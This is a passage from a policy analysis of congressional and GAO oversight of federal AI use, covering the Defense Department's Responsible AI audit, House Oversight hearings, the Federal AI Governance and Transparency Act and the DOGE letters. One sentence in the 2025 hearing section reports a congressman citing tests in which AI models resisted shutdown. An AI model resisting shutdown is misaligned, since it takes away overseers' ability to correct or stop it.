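The Department of Defense is outside the public inventory system, so GAO's audits are one of the few ways outsiders can learn how it governs AI. GAO published its latest report on the department (GAO-27-107837) on October 14, 2026, after a Senate report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2025 called for a review.

GAO examined AI uses, including automatic target recognition and AI agents, from selected parts of the department, such as military services and defense agencies. The department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026, so GAO's findings may not hold for the uses it did not examine.

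The review covered how the department carries out its own Responsible AI guidance. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and added six priority areas in 2021. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work, including tools and processes for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The plan made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance and left most of the execution to the department's components.

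GAO found that this officer had supported the work since 2022 but faced problems with collaboration and staffing. The department had a forum for resolving Responsible AI issues, and GAO recommended defining the members' roles and how often the forum should meet. GAO also recommended that the department address its workforce needs for Responsible AI.

Meanwhile, the department's priorities had shifted toward speed. In August 2025 it moved the chief AI officer down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. In a January 2026 strategy, it called for an "AI first" fighting force and stated that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The department has long argued that trustworthiness speeds up adoption, because troops will use tools they trust. But an agency audited against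 its own guidance can rewrite that guidance to make the standard easier to meet.

GAO had already made recommendations to the department on similar AI problems, but the department had not carried out all of them. This time GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to do so.

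## How the committee has pressed for compliance

Members of the House Oversight Committee have held hearings, drafted a bill and sent letters about federal AI. Each party has pressed harder when the other held the White House.

### The 2023 hearing

On September 14, 2023, the committee's technology subcommittee questioned three officials about how agencies use AI. GAO's audit of the inventories was still three months away, so members relied on Stanford HAI's white paper. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican in the chair, cited its findings that many agencies had posted no inventory and that DHS had left out an important facial recognition program. She also complained that OMB was more than two years late with its AI guidance, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). (OMB was nine days short of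 two years late.)

The main target was Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which worked with OMB on the consolidated inventory. Mace spent most of her five minutes asking how often Prabhakar had briefed President Biden on AI and how well he understood it, then asked what the office was doing about incomplete inventories. Prabhakar called the effort "very much work in progress" and said her office was working with agencies. With ten seconds left, Mace asked when OMB would issue the guidance. Prabhakar said "We will get there" but gave no date.

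Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, asked Prabhakar whether the public had a right to know how agencies use AI, and whether she would pledge to work for consistent, complete and accurate inventories. She agreed that the inventories were valuable and said the government would keep making progress on them, but she gave no deadline and did not name any agency that would correct its list.

Eric Hysen, DHS's chief information officer and, as of that day, its first chief AI officer, also testified. He described airport face matching as one of the department's successes. Nobody asked him why DHS had left a face-matching program out of its inventory, although he was the witness best placed to answer.

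Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's top Democrat, applauded the Biden administration for "proactively taking significant steps to ensure transparency." His main example was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement of principles from 2022. Connolly said the committee must hold agencies accountable for their choices about AI, but he did not mention the late guidance or the missing inventories. He asked no questions aloud, though he and Mace each submitted written questions for Prabhakar. The printed record lists these questions but does not include their text or any answers.

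OMB issued its guidance six months later. The hearing may have added some pressure, but Prabhakar had testified that OMB was already drafting the guidance and that the White House was preparing an executive order on AI.

### A bill to put the rules in one law

At the hearing Mace said she was working on legislation. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced H.R. 7532, the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, on March 5, 2024. Mace, Langworthy and one other Republican cosponsored it, along with four Democrats, including Connolly and Jamie Raskin, then the committee's top Democrat. Two days later, the committee approved the bill 36 to 3.

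The bill's main new requirement was a governance charter, a public document about one AI system that would go well beyond an inventory entry. The House Oversight Committee's formal report on the bill, *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), includes the full text. An agency would have to publish a charter before using any system that OMB's guidance defined as high-risk, or that was trained on, used or produced records about individuals covered by the Privacy Act.

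Several of the required contents match gaps that auditors and journalists have found in particular systems.

| A charter would state | A gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| What kind of data the developers used for training and testing, or why the agency cannot say | CISA had no record of where the data behind its privacy tool came from |
| Which officials answer for the system's outputs and maintenance | CISA had defined no roles specific to that tool |
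| How the agency monitors the system, how often, and who does it | ICE reported "sufficient" monitoring of Mobile Fortify without giving details |
| Whether the system informs decisions, and how people can appeal | Agencies can treat a tool as outside the high-impact rules when officers review its output |

The charter would list audits and tests but would not have to give their results. A reader could learn that someone had tested Mobile Fortify but not how often it identified the wrong person.

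The bill would have gone further than OMB's current rules for high-impact uses. It would have required agencies to have procedures for notifying people about decisions that AI "substantively and meaningfully informed," even if a human made the final choice. That wording would have made it harder to exclude a tool like ELITE, which suggests addresses to immigration officers. But the charter requirement would still have had gaps. The Privacy Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so DHS might have argued that some immigration systems needed no charter unless OMB classed them as high-risk. National security systems would have needed only a nonpublic charter, and an agency head could have waived publication with OMB's approval after notifying Congress and the inspector general.

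Under the bill, the General Services Administration would have collected the charters on one searchable public site, the Federal AI System Inventory. The site would have supplemented the existing use-case inventories, since one system can serve several uses. The bill did not extend agencies' legal duty to keep those inventories, so that duty would still have expired in 2028.

The bill would also have required each agency's inspector general to review the agency's charters and AI policies every two years, and GAO to report periodically on whether the law was working. Contractors would have had to give agencies the information needed for the charters. If an agency failed to comply, OMB could have used its existing power to enforce technology rules through the budget.

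In exchange, the bill would have repealed the section of the AI in Government Act that requires OMB guidance and agency plans, along with two overlapping parts of the Advancing American AI Act. The drafting needed more work. Under one clause, OMB would have had to use a working group created by a provision that another clause repealed. The committee also described the bill as requiring an updated charter within 30 days of a major change, but the text required one "not less than 30 days after" the change.

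The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $6 million over 2024–2029. The figure was low because the office expected existing executive orders and memoranda to satisfy most of the requirements. But a president can withdraw those documents, and the estimate did not include what the law would cost if agencies had to start from scratch.

In its case for the bill, the committee used only the counts from GAO's audit, reporting about 200 current uses of AI and 1,000 planned ones. The second figure is too high. The committee appears to have added the 516 planned uses GAO found to another 497 for which the inventories gave no valid stage. It cited the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as evidence that agencies' information was inconsistent, but did not mention GAO's finding that 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors.

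Comer filed the committee's report on December 18, 2024, more than nine months after the vote. The filing put the bill on the House calendar, where it expired when the Congress ended about two weeks later.

### The DOGE letters

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 reversed the parties' roles. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) sent staff into many agencies, and news organizations reported that these staff were putting government data into AI tools.

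Connolly, by then the full committee's top Democrat, wrote to the 24 CFO Act agencies on March 6 to ask about their DOGE teams, as announced in House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Connolly Launches Government-wide Investigation into Elon Musk’s DOGE Infiltration* (2025). In the letters, Connolly (2025) reminded agencies that the committee may investigate any matter at any time, though as a minority member he could not use that authority alone.

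On March 12, Connolly announced a second set of letters, about AI. He cited the Advancing American AI Act's requirement that agencies "prepare and maintain an inventory" of their AI uses, according to a WIRED story that The Jackpot reposted as *Democrats Demand Answers on DOGE's Use of AI*. FedScoop reported that he also warned that agencies risked breaking privacy and security laws if their AI vendors lacked approval from FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services. The vendor DOGE was reportedly using had no such approval, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Connolly wanted answers by March 26, according to his press release, which the political site Blue Virginia reposted.

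The inventory law gave Connolly good grounds to ask what AI DOGE was using, but not proof of a violation. Agencies update their public lists once a year, so a tool that arrived in February did not have to be listed by March. The question was still worth asking, because the 2025 consolidated inventory later omitted the AI that DOGE had brought into agencies.

It is unclear whether any agency answered the AI letters. In a summary dated April 1, six days after the deadline, House Oversight Democrats (2025) complained that the administration had failed to provide clear information about DOGE and AI, but this was one party's assessment. On April 30, Connolly wrote to the Department of Commerce again because it had not answered his March 6 letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2025). That letter was about access to sensitive data, so Commerce's failure to reply does not show whether it answered the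 AI questions.

Representative Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat, also introduced a resolution of inquiry, a House procedure for requesting information from the executive branch. If the committee did not act on it within 14 days, Democrats could try to bring it to the House floor, Government Executive (2025) reported. Stansbury helped lead a letter from 48 Democrats asking OMB to end unauthorized AI use and explain what DOGE was doing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use* (2025).

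The copy of that letter from Rep. Don Beyer's office cites the inventory law, Biden's revoked executive order on AI, and OMB memoranda from the Biden administration. Of these, the inventory law was the letter's strongest basis.

### The 2025 hearing

Connolly died in May 2025, and Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts led the Democrats when the full committee met on June 5 to discuss AI in government. Lynch opened by moving to subpoena Musk while many Democrats and few Republicans were in the room. The vote began after more than ten minutes of procedural argument, and by then enough Republicans had arrived to set the motion aside, 21 to 19. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), records the exchange.

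None of the five witnesses worked for a federal agency or for GAO, so none could answer for an agency's inventory. Two ran technology companies, two came from policy organizations, and the Democrats had invited the fifth, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the Harvard Kennedy School. Linda Miller, founder of the fraud-detection company TrackLight, had spent ten years at GAO.

The inventories came up only in passing. Miller listed them among the steps agencies had taken, then argued that compliance work was slowing adoption, which she called "anemic." Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, mentioned more than 2,000 AI uses while arguing for stronger oversight. Neither she nor Miller asked whether the inventories were complete.

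Members and witnesses cited GAO more often, but on other subjects. Mace used its figures on the cost of maintaining old computer systems, Wesley Bell of Missouri cited its warnings about shortages of skilled workers, and Miller referred to its work on fraud and responsible AI. Nobody mentioned the 35 recommendations from the 2023 audit, although 15 of them concerned inventories and GAO had listed all 15 as still open the previous August.

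Some claims also went unanswered because no agency witness testified. Pressley said nothing was stopping the Department of Health and Human Services from using AI to help decide who gets Medicaid. But OMB had issued its rules for high-impact uses two months earlier, although agencies still had until April 2026 to apply them to existing systems. An OMB official could have explained the rules, and members could have asked how OMB would enforce them.

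Most Republicans focused on barriers to adoption, and their witnesses supported them with serious arguments. Bhavin Shah, head of the AI company Moveworks, said his firm had spent three and a half years and more than $8.5 million to reach "ready" status under FedRAMP. Few small companies could afford that. Miller said fraud costs the government at least half a trillion dollars a year, while staff still check grant applicants by searching Google. If AI could stop even a small part of those losses, delaying it would also be expensive. She proposed letting agencies test AI in controlled trials with some of the usual rules suspended. Both witnesses had a commercial interest in easier government purchasing, but their complaints may still be valid.

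The Democrats' best argument concerned private data. Schneier said that keeping tax, health and personnel records in separate agencies had protected Americans because no single official or intruder could easily see everything about a person. Combining the records and analyzing them with AI, he said, would remove that protection. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania added that Michigan had refunded $21 million to residents after an automated system falsely accused them of unemployment fraud. Her example is relevant to Miller's proposal because a fraud detector can also cut off people who are entitled to help.

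The allegations about DOGE were harder to assess because they rested largely on news reports and whistleblowers. Schneier acknowledged that nobody outside knew what data had left the government or where it had gone. That uncertainty was a good reason to question DOGE officials under oath, but it did not prove the full harm some Democrats described.

The parties' positions were more compatible than they sounded at the hearing, because Congress could make FedRAMP approval cheaper and still require every vendor to get it. Shah objected to the program's cost but praised the security practices his company had learned from it. Connolly had objected that DOGE appeared to be using a vendor that had not gone through FedRAMP.

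Some Republicans also wanted more caution. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania cited tests in which AI models had resisted shutdown, and asked why the committee was encouraging their use in national defense before developers had fixed the problem. The committee's summary, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead emphasized removing "unnecessary obstacles" and supporting President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

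### Scrutiny and the party in power

Republicans' demands changed. In 2023 Mace promised to keep insisting that the administration carry out the laws that safeguard government AI, but at a hearing she opened in 2025, no Republican asked whether agencies were obeying them. GAO had not confirmed that agencies had fixed their inventories, and the committee could still ask about them. Republicans could reply that OMB had by then issued the overdue guidance and that the Trump administration had kept the inventories.

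The Republicans' emphasis had started to shift while Biden was still president. After his October 2023 order on AI, they began to object that the White House was doing too much. The subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI" on March 21, 2024, two weeks after the committee approved H.R. 7532. A dislike of regulation therefore explains part of the change, although they were criticizing a Democratic president both before and after it.

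Connolly also changed his approach. He praised Biden's transparency although agencies had failed to publish inventories, then invoked the inventory law against Trump's agencies 18 months later. Democrats can fairly argue that putting private data into unapproved tools would be much worse than posting a list late. That justifies greater urgency in 2025 but does not explain why Connolly passed over the missing inventories in 2023.

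H.R. 7532 is the best evidence against a purely partisan explanation. Democrats helped write tougher rules for agencies under their own president, and Republicans supported them even though they would also have bound the next Republican administration. Members find it easier to agree on rules for future administrations than to question an ally about rules already in force.

### The committee in 2026

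The committee showed little public sign of pressing agencies about their AI inventories in 2026. It may have done more in private, since committee staff often seek information without announcing it. The House Oversight Committee's list of releases shows that Comer criticized a plan to use AI surveillance on property owners in Washington, D.C., but that plan belonged to the city government. The majority was willing to use compulsion in other investigations. The same list shows that Comer scheduled a September vote on recommending contempt charges against the financier Leon Black for defying subpoenas.

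In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked about record keeping, vendor contracts and cybersecurity. As with Connolly's letters, the administration could decline the request.

GAO had also met resistance over DOGE. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that after an 18-month audit, GAO could not tell whether agencies had protected the public's data. Four agencies gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and VA did not engage with the auditors. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.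 The Oversight Committee could subpoena the missing records.
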